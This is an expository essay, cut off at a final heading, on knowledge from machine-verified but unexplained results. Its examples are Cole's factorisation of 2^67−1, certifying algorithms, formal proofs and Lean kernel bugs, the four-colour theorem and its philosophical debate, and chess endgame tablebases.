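# Verified but unexplained machine results and the value of human understanding

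## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

Computers now produce results that people can check and rely on but that nobody can explain. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, trace this situation back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. By this theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians at the time worried that the program might contain a hidden bug. They also asked what a theorem was worth to people who could not see for themselves why it was true, a question that even a perfect program would have left open.

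Truth, warrant and understanding are easy to confuse. Whether a result is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Warrant is what makes belief in a result reasonable enough to count as knowledge if the result is true. It can come from a proof, a careful measurement or the word of a reliable expert. Understanding is a grasp of why the result holds. Someone who understands a result can explain it, apply the explanation to new cases and say what would have to change for the result to fail.

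Number theorists had examples of the difference long before they had computers. Many of them studied which numbers of the form 2^p − 1, with p prime, are themselves prime. In 1886 Paul Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher, offered a proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime. His conclusion was correct, but Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, called the proof "hardly satisfactory" and confirmed the result with his own computation. According to *How Cole factored 2^67*, an unfinished historical reconstruction, another of Seelhoff's proofs from the same year reached the false conclusion that 20,408,568,497 is prime. That number equals 9,719 × 2,099,863.

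### Cole's factorisation

The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, had been on Marin Mersenne's list of primes since 1644 when Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated it was not prime. His method could tell whether a number is prime without looking for its factors, so he could conclude that 2^67 − 1 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) without knowing what those smaller numbers were. Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University presented them at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York on 31 October 1903. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he gave the talk in silence, working out 2^67 − 1 and then multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to get the same number. He told E. T. Bell in 1911 that the search had taken "three years of Sundays."

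The published paper gives an idea of where the Sundays went. Cole first collected some two dozen "quadratic remainders", numbers that a perfect square can leave behind on division by 2^67 − 1. Each one rules out about half of the possible factors, so twenty-four of them would cut sixteen million candidates to one or two. He sifted the first sixteen million numbers in this way and found nothing. Then he changed the target. Any product of two odd numbers u and v is a difference of two squares:

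uv = (½(u + v))² − (½(u − v))²

So Cole could look for half the sum of the factors instead of the factors themselves, and each suitable remainder cuts the possibilities for half the sum to about a quarter. His first conditions narrowed it to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384. Five more remainders left x = 287, so half the sum is 381,015,982,504. Half the difference is then 380,822,274,783, and subtracting and adding the two gives the factors.

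A reader can check Cole's factorization by multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the smaller factor by trial division takes far more work. Cole knew at the outset that any factor must have the form 1608k + 1 or 1608k + 1207. That rules out nearly all numbers, but about 240,000 candidates remain up to the right one, and each requires long division of a 21-digit number. Checking can be so much easier than finding because the checker doesn't have to test the wrong candidates.

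The check also does not depend on how Cole found his factors. At one stage he relied on an assumption about the number −23 that he had not proved, but this did no harm because multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. By contrast, his fruitless search through the first sixteen million numbers left nothing that a doubter could check without repeating the search.

The multiplication does not explain why these two numbers are the factors, but there is a partial reason. Both leave remainder 1 on division by 67; ProofWiki's *Composite Mersenne Number/Examples/M67* writes them as 2 × 1,445,580 × 67 + 1 and 2 × 5,685,360,129 × 67 + 1. Any prime q that divides 2^67 − 1 must leave this remainder. Since 2^67 leaves remainder 1 on division by q, the remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on repeat in a cycle whose length divides 67. Because 67 is prime and the cycle is longer than one step, its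 length is exactly 67. By a theorem of Fermat's, 2^(q−1) also leaves remainder 1 on division by q, so q − 1 must be a multiple of 67.

Someone who understands that argument can apply it to every other prime exponent and explain why it fails for an exponent like 6. The number 2^6 − 1 is 63, which is divisible by 3 even though 3 − 1 is not a multiple of 6. This can happen because 6 is not prime, so shorter cycles are possible. But the argument explains only the form of the factors, not why the multiplier is 1,445,580. The product on Cole's blackboard doesn't help anyone factor the next number of this kind, either. They could reuse his method, but they would have to do another long search.

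### What a check consists of

Computer scientists would call Cole's pair of factors a *certificate*, meaning data delivered with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer without repeating the search. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) explains the idea with the problem of whether every point in a network can be coloured red or blue so that linked points always differ. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also provides the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of points if the answer is no. Such a loop can't be coloured as required. In a loop of five, for example, alternating red and blue gives the fifth point the same colour as the first, to which it is linked.

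That odd loop explains more than Cole's factors do, because it shows what prevents a colouring. Certificates vary a good deal in how much they explain, and the definition doesn't require them to explain anything.

The case for certificates grew out of a bug in LEDA, a library of programs maintained by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. One of its programs tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing links. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it. They needed some days to find the bug. Afterwards they had the program back up every "no" with a certificate, which was one of two small forbidden patterns found inside the network. A user has to know only that a network containing such a pattern cannot be drawn without crossings. The user doesn't need to understand the much harder theorem that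 every network that can't be drawn this way contains one. Alkassar and colleagues say one advantage of certificates is that people can trust a program without understanding it. They also report that one published LEDA checker, a short program for a different problem, had left out a test it needed, so simple checkers are easier to get right but can still be wrong.

For most theorems the certificate is a proof, and the proofs that mathematicians write for each other skip routine steps and rely on the reader's intuition. A *formal proof* includes every step. Harrison (2008) defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed stock of steps, usually designed so that a purely mechanical process can check each one. People, and now AI systems, write and check such proofs in a *proof assistant*, which Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, describes as interactive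 software for preparing proof scripts that a computer can verify directly from the rules of logic and the axioms of mathematics. Formal proofs are seldom pleasant to read. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, fills a few hundred printed pages, and the formal version takes up about half a million lines of code, according to Yu and Jia.

A proof assistant is a large program and has bugs, so its designers concentrate trust in a small part called the *kernel*, which accepts or rejects each step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the kernel only checks finished proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that the kernel must check the output of the tools that help a user build a proof, so a bug in one of those tools cannot by itself let a false theorem through.

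A mistake in the kernel can let a false proof pass. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The disproof was worthless because it exploited a missing test in the kernel, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) lists as repaired three days later. The false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel that another programmer had written independently. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, found that this had taken two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both up to date.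 But a second checker helps only to the extent that its errors are separate from the first's, and a third checker shared the official kernel's bug because its author had carried over that part of the design.

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against a *specification*, the exact statement of what the result is supposed to satisfy. Somebody has to write that specification and can get it wrong. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's last theorem: for n greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians who state it this way tacitly assume that the natural numbers start at 1. If they start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and any kernel will correctly accept a formal proof that the statement is false. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that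 Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". For proofs from an untrusted source, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, it recommends writing the specification separately, in a trusted setting, and then running several kernels on the proof. It still lists human error in the specification as an open risk.

### Two views of what knowledge needs

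Here, a result is *verified* if it has passed a check that it would very probably have failed had it been false. On one view, verification is enough for knowledge. Anyone who multiplies Cole's factors knows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and knows it as well as Cole did. On this view, an explanation would be welcome and might lead to further results, but the knowledge is no weaker without it.

The opposing view goes back to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific knowledge from the fourth century BC. Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why, and illustrated the difference with two valid arguments. The first is that the planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. The second is that the planets are near, and what is near does not twinkle, so the planets do not twinkle. The first argument establishes a fact,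 but only the second gives a reason, because the planets' nearness explains why they do not twinkle and not the other way round. One person may know the fact while another knows the reason. In Aristotle's example, the physician knows that round wounds heal more slowly, but it takes a geometer to know why.

Lucas's test for primes fits the first pattern closely. A composite number fails the test because it is composite, so the failure shows that it is composite, much as a planet's steady light shows that it is near. Cole's factors are harder to place, because the same evidence can explain one fact and only establish another. The factors show what makes the number composite, since being composite means having such factors, but they don't explain why the number has those factors and no others.

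The depth of the disagreement depends partly on how one word is translated. In Jonathan Barnes's translation of Aristotle, the fact and the reason why are two things one can *understand*, while in G. Mure's, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of *knowledge*. If explanation is a further good on top of knowledge, a defender of checking can agree with nearly everything Aristotle wrote. The views conflict only if full knowledge requires knowing the reason, and the argument over machine results matters in that form.

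Yu and Jia describe a similar present-day dispute, in which both sides go further. Their "skeptical traditionalist" holds that an argument no human mind can follow is not a proof at all. This is a stronger claim than Aristotle's, since he accepted that the argument from twinkling demonstrates its conclusion. Their "accelerationist" would let machines lead and expects understanding to come later, as rigorous foundations for calculus came more than a century after Newton. One can hold that checking suffices for knowledge without sharing that optimism. Klowden and Tao welcome AI tools in mathematics but do not assume that understanding will follow. They warn that a system trained only for formal correctness may produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give readers little idea of why the argument works or where else it might apply.

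Evidence can bear on this dispute. If checking is enough, people should be able to rely on an unexplained result, build on it and catch its errors about as well as with an explained one. Otherwise, they should lack some ability that better checking does not restore, such as being able to tell when a result no longer applies.

The seven cases that follow rely on checking to different degrees. In four of them, the result is a proof and the check covers every step: the four-colour theorem, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, the parts of OpenAI's 722 papers covered by checked code, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI in November 2026. A false result could get through only if the checker or the specification were faulty. Coverage is just as complete for chess endgames with few pieces, because programs have calculated the outcome of every possible position, but the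 result is a table of outcomes rather than an argument.

The evidence that a Go or chess program's move is good is much weaker. It is mostly the program's record of wins, which shows that the program plays well, but any particular move could still be a blunder that no opponent punished. Scientific models that predict without offering a theory are trusted because their predictions agree with measurements. Those measurements cover only some cases, and without a theory it is hard to tell how different a new case can be before the predictions fail.

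## The four-colour theorem

In October 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that he needed only four colours. He asked whether four would be enough for every map. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, follows the question from there to the computer proof of 1976. Colouring a map with four colours proves that four are enough for that map, and a reader can check the result by looking along the borders to see that no two neighbours match. (Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) But there are infinitely many maps, so colouring them one at a time can't rule out a map that needs five colours.

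Mathematicians usually turn the map into a network, or planar graph. Each country becomes a point, and a link joins two points if their countries share a border. The number of links at a point is its *degree*. Adding links never makes a network easier to colour, so a proof need only cover networks in which every area between the links, including the area outside, is a triangle.

The proofs all start by supposing that the theorem is false. Some networks then need a fifth colour, and one of these has the fewest points. If you remove any point from this *smallest counterexample*, four colours are enough for what remains. The proofs then show that no such network exists.

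### Kempe's proof and the mistake in it

A connected network with V points, E links and F areas satisfies Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. When all the areas are triangles, each has three links and each link borders two areas, so 3F = 2E. Together these equations give 2E = 6V − 12. Each point's *charge* is 6 minus its degree. The degrees add up to 2E, because every link has two ends, so the charges add up to 6V − 2E, which is 12.

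Since the total is positive, at least one point has a positive charge and therefore a degree of 5 or less. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley, published a proof that relied on such a point. He removed the point from the smallest counterexample, coloured the rest with four colours and then put it back.

If the missing point has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is free for it. If it has four, they may use up all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around the point. Kempe starts at the red neighbour and follows links through red and blue points only. Mathematicians now call the points reached this way a *Kempe chain*. If the chain misses the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout the chain turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing point. If the chain reaches the blue neighbour, it closes a loop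 through the missing point, with the green neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A green and yellow chain can't cross that loop, so swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts at the green neighbour frees green.

With five neighbours, the colours in order around the point might be red, green, blue, yellow and green. If the red neighbour's red–blue chain misses the blue neighbour, or its red–yellow chain misses the yellow one, a single swap frees red as before. Otherwise, the red–blue chain cuts the first green neighbour off from the yellow one, so a swap can turn it yellow. The red–yellow chain cuts the second green neighbour off from the blue one, so another swap can turn it blue. Kempe concluded that green was now free.

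Either swap works alone, but doing both can fail. The red–blue and red–yellow chains may cross at a red point, and then the first swap can turn a yellow point of the red–yellow chain green, which opens a gap in the barrier. The second green neighbour's green–blue chain can then run through the gap to the blue neighbour, and the second swap turns that neighbour green. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890.

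Early proofs of the four-colour theorem were short enough for any mathematician to read, but they could still be wrong. The error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years. Peter Tait's proof of 1880 relied on a false assumption about Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. William Tutte disproved that assumption only in 1946.

Heawood saved enough of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours suffice. With five colours, a point of degree 5 is a problem only if its neighbours all have different colours, and then Kempe's argument for four neighbours works unchanged.

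### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's approach needs an *unavoidable set*, which is a list of patterns such that every triangulated network contains at least one of them, and a proof that each pattern is *reducible*, meaning that it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. Mathematicians usually show this by proving that any colouring of the rest of the network extends to the pattern, if necessary after some swaps. A finite unavoidable set of reducible patterns would prove the theorem. Kempe's set consisted of single points of degree 5 or less, and he could reduce all of them except the point of degree 5.

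In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced the single degree-5 point with two larger patterns: two linked degree-5 points, and a degree-5 point linked to a degree-6 point. Wilson proves that the new set is unavoidable by *discharging*, a method that Heinrich Heesch developed later. Suppose that a network has no points of degree below 5 and contains neither of Wernicke's patterns. Only the degree-5 points have a positive charge, of 1 each, and all their neighbours have degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 point then sends one-fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour. The total is still 12, but the degree-5 points now have charge 0, like the degree-6 points.

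A degree-7 point began at −1, so it would need contributions from at least six of its seven neighbours to become positive. The seven neighbours form a ring, so at least two of those six would be linked to each other, which the supposition excludes. Points of higher degree also stay negative. No point has a positive charge, yet the charges add up to 12, so a network of this kind can't exist.

Reducibility is checked differently, by going through the colourings of a ring of points. In 1913 George Birkhoff examined a diamond of four linked degree-5 points with a ring of six points around it. The ring can be coloured in 31 ways, if colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as the same. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after suitable colour swaps. A person can check 31 cases, but the number roughly triples with each point added to the ring,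 reaching 22,144 for twelve points and 199,291 for fourteen.

Heesch thought that a suitable unavoidable set existed and might contain ten thousand patterns. When he lectured on it at Kiel in 1948, he had finished five hundred, at about one a day. Wolfgang Haken was a student in the audience. In the 1960s Heesch and Karl Dürre began using a computer, which could take six hours to check one pattern with a ring of twelve. They estimated that the whole list would take fifty thousand hours. Patterns with smaller rings would not have been enough, because Edward Moore had constructed a map containing no reducible pattern with a ring smaller than twelve.

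### The proof of 1976

Haken and Kenneth Appel, both at the University of Illinois, set out to find an unavoidable set whose patterns were small enough for the computers of the day. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* that the original set had about two thousand patterns. The version in their 1989 book had 1,482, according to Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. A computer tested the patterns for reducibility. In a 1986 description quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Appel and Haken mention about twelve hundred hours of computer time and say that a reader would have to go through 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche.

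Much of that material was worked out by hand. To show that the set was unavoidable, Appel and Haken used more than three hundred discharging rules, whose effects people had to check case by case. When Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977, according to Appel, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one that depended on 700 pages of hand calculation.

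In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found an error in the hand-checked part. Appel and Haken corrected it and argued that errors of this kind did not threaten the result. Haken had already told Lipton that if one of the patterns turned out not to be reducible, he could easily replace it. Knowing how an argument would survive a failure is part of understanding it. Haken knew this from years of work on the problem, but a reader could not easily learn it from the microfiche.

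### Which doubts the later proofs removed

In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues gave two reasons why mathematicians had not fully accepted the existing proof. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant to be checked by hand. The second reason worried them more. In 1993 they began to read the proof, "mainly for our own peace of mind", but soon gave up. Testing reducibility would have meant typing descriptions of some 1,400 networks into a computer, and that was not even the most controversial part of the proof. They decided it would be easier to make a new one.

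Their proof follows the same plan, with 633 patterns and 32 discharging rules. They wrote the argument for unavoidability in a formal style that a person could check in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. This dealt with the doubt about the hand calculations. Reducibility still needed a computer, although the main calculation took less than a minute for the largest rings, which were of size fourteen. Anyone could download the programs and run them, but rerunning a faulty program would repeat its errors.

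Gonthier addressed that weakness in *Formal Proof*. In 2000 he set out to prove, in the proof assistant Coq, that part of the 1997 code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to check that he had correctly specified what the code should do. He could do that only by formalising the entire proof, which he finished in 2005. In the formal version, a program tests patterns for reducibility, and a theorem checked by Coq guarantees that any pattern the program accepts is reducible. The proof for each pattern then needs only a few lines, though some of those lines cover about twenty million cases.

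The theorem's formal statement also needed attention. Gonthier first proved a statement about abstract structures that took some 5,000 lines of combinatorics to define, and a sceptic would have had to read all of them to make sure the statement was about maps. He therefore went on to prove the theorem for regions of the ordinary plane. The statement of this version depends on about 40 lines of basic topology and 100 lines describing the real numbers.

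Gonthier thus removed the doubts about programming errors in the proof and about the connection between the code and the written argument. There could still be a fault in Coq's kernel, in the hardware or in those 140 lines. Toft and Jensen note in *Problem 2.1* that a computer still does the checking, but with software made for mathematical proofs in general. A fault in a general checker has many more chances to come to light than a fault in a program that only colours maps.

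### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979, between the first proof and these later ones, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's work as a proof would change what the word means. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument along these lines:

1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, are convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
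2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in those calculations rests on evidence that the machine works properly, and this is empirical evidence, like the evidence behind an experiment.
4. So to accept the theorem as proved is to change the concept of proof and to let empirical evidence into mathematics.

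Philosophers had traditionally held that mathematics is *a priori*, meaning that people can know it by reasoning alone. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem people knew *a posteriori*, or through experience.

Paul Teller's 1980 reply disputes the premise that a proof has to be surveyable. In his view, Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense if it is too complex for a particular reader to follow, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow, provided that it uses ordinary methods. People may reasonably worry that it contains a mistake, but that doesn't make it a different kind of proof. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar position and adds that surveyability and formalisability often conflict. Gonthier's proof, for example, is completely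 formal but no easier to survey in full.

Teller's distinction makes it hard to argue that the concept of proof has changed, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a correct proof exists. Tymoczko had raised that question too, writing that no mathematician had seen either a proof of the theorem or "a proof that it has a proof".

Whether the proof is unsurveyable depends on what surveying means. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. They borrow Bassler's distinction between *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, and *global* surveyability, the ability to see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, because a reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible patterns would prove the theorem without being able to check that even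 one pattern with a ring of fourteen is reducible.

Edward Swart disputed how unusual the proof was. He pointed out that a proof by cases shows that the theorem holds if certain cases have a certain property, lists those cases and then tests them. The proof has the same form whether the tests can be done in one's head or would take too long without a computer. Some proofs by cases were already very long. In 1968 Øystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved the theorem for maps of up to 40 countries, with so many special cases that they left the full details in a library at Yale.

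Swart (1980) also rejected the conclusion that the theorem is a posteriori, arguing that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. Yet he introduced a category between conjecture and theorem. Calude (2001) reports that Swart called its members "agrograms" and describes them as true statements that people have verified as well as they can but that lack a theorem's full authority. This concedes part of Tymoczko's point, because it treats how a result was checked as relevant to its standing.

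Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof relies on empirical evidence but denied that this was new. Calculation relies partly on such evidence whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies Cole's two factors on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly, and trusts the answer partly because careful people usually get such sums right. Kempe's proof supports this reply, because his readers could survey every step and still missed the error for eleven years.

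This seems the best of the replies, partly because it still holds for the formal proof. Gonthier says that a proof checker's validity can be established empirically, because it runs on many inputs. Formalisation therefore makes the empirical part smaller and better tested but does not remove it. Dag Prawitz accepted in 2008 that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. If he is right, the theorem may be no less certain for being known a posteriori. Tyler Burge, and later Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, argued instead that people can gain a priori knowledge through computers.

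### What the proofs teach

A second complaint is that the proof gives no insight, which checking it for errors would not change. Paul Halmos objected on grounds of both reliability and insight. By Calude's account, he gave a proof by computer as much credit as the word of a "reputable fortune teller". He also said that "we don't learn anything from the proof". At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, Lipton heard Paul Cohen argue that the purpose of a proof is to give insight into a problem, not to check that something is true. William Thurston had already written in 1994 that the controversy reflected a wish for understanding more than a doubt about the theorem.

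Formalising the proof answered the complaint about errors, and Gonthier unexpectedly learned some mathematics from it. A proof assistant can't use pictures, so he needed a way to state that a network is flat without drawing it, and he found one he believed was new. Casselman (2008) remarks in *About the Cover* that formalising a proof very often makes the original clearer to people. Here the gain was mostly in the treatment of flatness. The formal proof still tests the 633 patterns by calculation, and nobody learned from it why those patterns are reducible.

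In the proof of the five-colour theorem, one argument about chains that cannot cross deals with every difficult case, and a reader can see how it uses the fifth colour. The four-colour proof has no comparable argument for the larger patterns, and each is shown to be reducible by a long calculation over the colourings of its ring. Heesch could tell by looking at a pattern, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether it was reducible, and Haken had a similar gift, supported by rules of thumb. Their success suggests that reducible patterns have something in common that no one has yet stated in a proof. Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, still described the theorem afterwards as "not yet fully understood" (*An update on the Four-Color Theorem*).

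The proof that Inoue and colleagues published in March 2026 adds some understanding, though it relies on computers more than any earlier proof. Earlier proofs established only that a network contains at least one reducible pattern or one short loop that also allows a reduction, and they found it where positive charge remained after discharging. The new proof shows that the number of such patterns and loops is proportional to the size of the network, and that they occur even in large "flat" regions where the charge after discharging is exactly zero. Reductions are therefore available almost anywhere in the network.

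This has a practical use. The 1997 proof came with a colouring method that removes one pattern or loop at a time, so a network ten times as large can take a hundred times as long. Removing many at once is much faster, and by October the team had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network (*Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*, by Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). Nobody could have got this method just from knowing that every map has a four-colouring, or from the older proofs, which did not show that there were enough patterns to remove at once.

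The new proof uses more than 8,200 patterns, which no person needs to look at. The programs also handle more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They did not produce a formal proof, because the computation is much larger than Gonthier's and a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of the programming language C++. They asked Google's AI model Gemini to check their work, but said that this guaranteed nothing. Their stronger theorem therefore explains more than Gonthier's but has been checked less rigorously.

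None of this removes the need for a computer. A February 2026 paper, *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem*, offers an argument by hand that builds a coloured map region by region. But Inoue and colleagues wrote in October that all correct proofs use computers, and that people have regularly published incorrect ones for more than a century. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports that some experts still think a short proof exists.

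Lipton has suggested the more modest goal of finding short certificates of reducibility, which a computer would search for and people would check by hand. People could then verify the existing proofs without a computer, but the certificates might explain no more about why four colours suffice than Cole's factors do about why 2^67 − 1 is composite.

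## Chess endgames solved by exhaustive calculation

A chess ending with a few pieces is finite from the start, whereas people had to reduce the four-colour theorem to a finite list of patterns before computers could help. A computer can go through every position in the ending and work out the result with best play by both sides and the number of moves to the end. Chess players call the resulting table a *tablebase*. Its results are exact, unlike engine evaluations made without exhaustive proof.

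### A game with counters

A much smaller game shows how to build such a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. It is easiest to start from the end, when the pile is empty. The player to move has then lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one, two or three counters, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four and win.

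A pile is won if at least one move leads to a lost pile, and lost if every move leads to a won pile. The following table applies this rule to piles of up to twelve, where W means that the player to move wins and L that they lose. The third row counts both players' turns until the pile is empty if the winner makes no mistake.

| Counters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
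| Result | L | W | W | W | L | W | W | W | L | W | W | W | L |
| Turns left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Take | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |

The lost piles are the multiples of four, because if you leave your opponent one of these, you can answer one counter with three, two with two and three with one. Each exchange removes four counters, so your opponent keeps facing multiples of four and eventually faces zero.

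For piles of up to twelve, the table and the rule "leave a multiple of four" agree. The table has no entry for a pile of 1,000,002, but anyone who knows the rule will take two. Someone who understands why the rule works can also adapt it if the game changes. If players may take up to four counters, for example, they should leave multiples of five. Someone with only the table would have to calculate a new one.

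### Working backwards from checkmate

Building a table from the end in this way is called *retrograde analysis*. Richard Bellman proposed it for chess endings in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis covered several endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, a co-creator of Unix, tabulated the ending of king and queen against king and rook.

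In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts Thompson's explanation of the method. The computer lists all 1.9 million positions and marks with a 0 those in which one side is checkmated. It then takes back one move from each of these and marks the resulting positions with a 1, because the player to move can give mate at once. It marks a position with a 2 if every legal move from it leads to a position already marked. The computer repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions. The calculation took half a day on a mainframe and marked over 1.7 million positions. In most of the others, the side with the queen cannot force a win.

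The longest wins take 31 moves, counting until White mates or captures the rook, after which winning is easy. Counting until mate, the longest win takes 35.

A capture leads to an ending with one piece fewer, so the computer needs the tables for smaller endings first. Once a table is finished, another program can check that its entries agree. If a position is listed as a mate for White in three turns, counting both players' turns, White must have a move to a position listed as lost for Black in two. Unlike Cole's factors, a tablebase has no short check, because the second program also has to visit every position. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known way to validate a table was to compare it with another built from scratch. While they were building their own table, a move to a new computer exposed discrepancies that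 took five months to sort out.

Even a correct tablebase may lack the solution a player is looking for, because tablebases leave out castling, a special move of the king and rook. Erik Pogosyants composed a problem in which White castles and gives checkmate on the second move. The tablebase doesn't include this solution, but it does contain another win that takes 33 moves.

Many tables also ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Tablebases showed that some endings take longer than that to win, so in 1988 the international chess federation allowed seventy-five moves in six of them. It cancelled these exceptions in 1992, so a position that a table lists as won can again end in a draw in a tournament.

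Players rely on these verdicts without an explanation. Since 2014 the rules of international correspondence chess have let a player claim a win or a draw from a six-piece table, and since 2020 from a seven-piece table. The organisers exempted these claims from the fifty-move rule so that results would match the table.

### The longest wins

In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with rook and knight against two knights that White can win only after hundreds of moves. Later calculation put the mate at move 262, the longest with six pieces. In 2012 a team at Moscow State University found a mate in 549 moves while completing tables for seven pieces on the Lomonosov supercomputer. In both positions, following every reply to the end proves that the first move wins, but nobody knows a rule for finding that move without the table.

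The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's wins and found it eerie. He thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. To find out what grandmasters could make of such play, Michie and Hayes-Michie sent thirteen of them one of the longest wins in the ending of two bishops against queen and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used in public. The other ten may have been busy, so their silence is weak evidence about what they understood, but Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity of the problem had awed them.

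Without an explanation for the long wins, it is also hard to predict how long they can get. The forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progress* includes a reposted forecast that there was strong hope of finding an eight-piece mate in more than 1,000 moves, partly because the record had doubled from six pieces to seven. No one has found one so far. In 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves to reach mate, a winning capture or a winning promotion (the exchange of a pawn for a stronger piece at the far end of the board). By the same count, he and Yakov Konoval had found a seven-piece win of 517 moves in 2006. His eight-piece search covered only selected endings, so a longer win may still exist.

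A complete eight-piece table would have about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, almost a hundred times as many as the seven-piece table. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Kirill Kryukov counts 87 trillion positions in the largest eight-piece ending alone. The free chess site Lichess put a partial table online in 2025. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it contains only 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practical games, and complete tables are "not on the horizon".

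Normally, a pawn's promotion leads to a different eight-piece ending, which a computer has to solve before the original one. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, it would have to generate 175 endings. The partial Lichess table covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already in the tables. Every other move leads to another position with the same blocked pair, so the computer could build this table without solving the other eight-piece positions. Positions with such a pair are common in play because a game starts with opposing pawns on all eight files, and one of these pairs often survives.

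Like the rule for the counters, this argument extends beyond its original case. It works for some nine-piece positions with two blocked pairs. It explains why the partial table can be complete in itself, but not why any particular position in it is won.

### What people have learned from the tables

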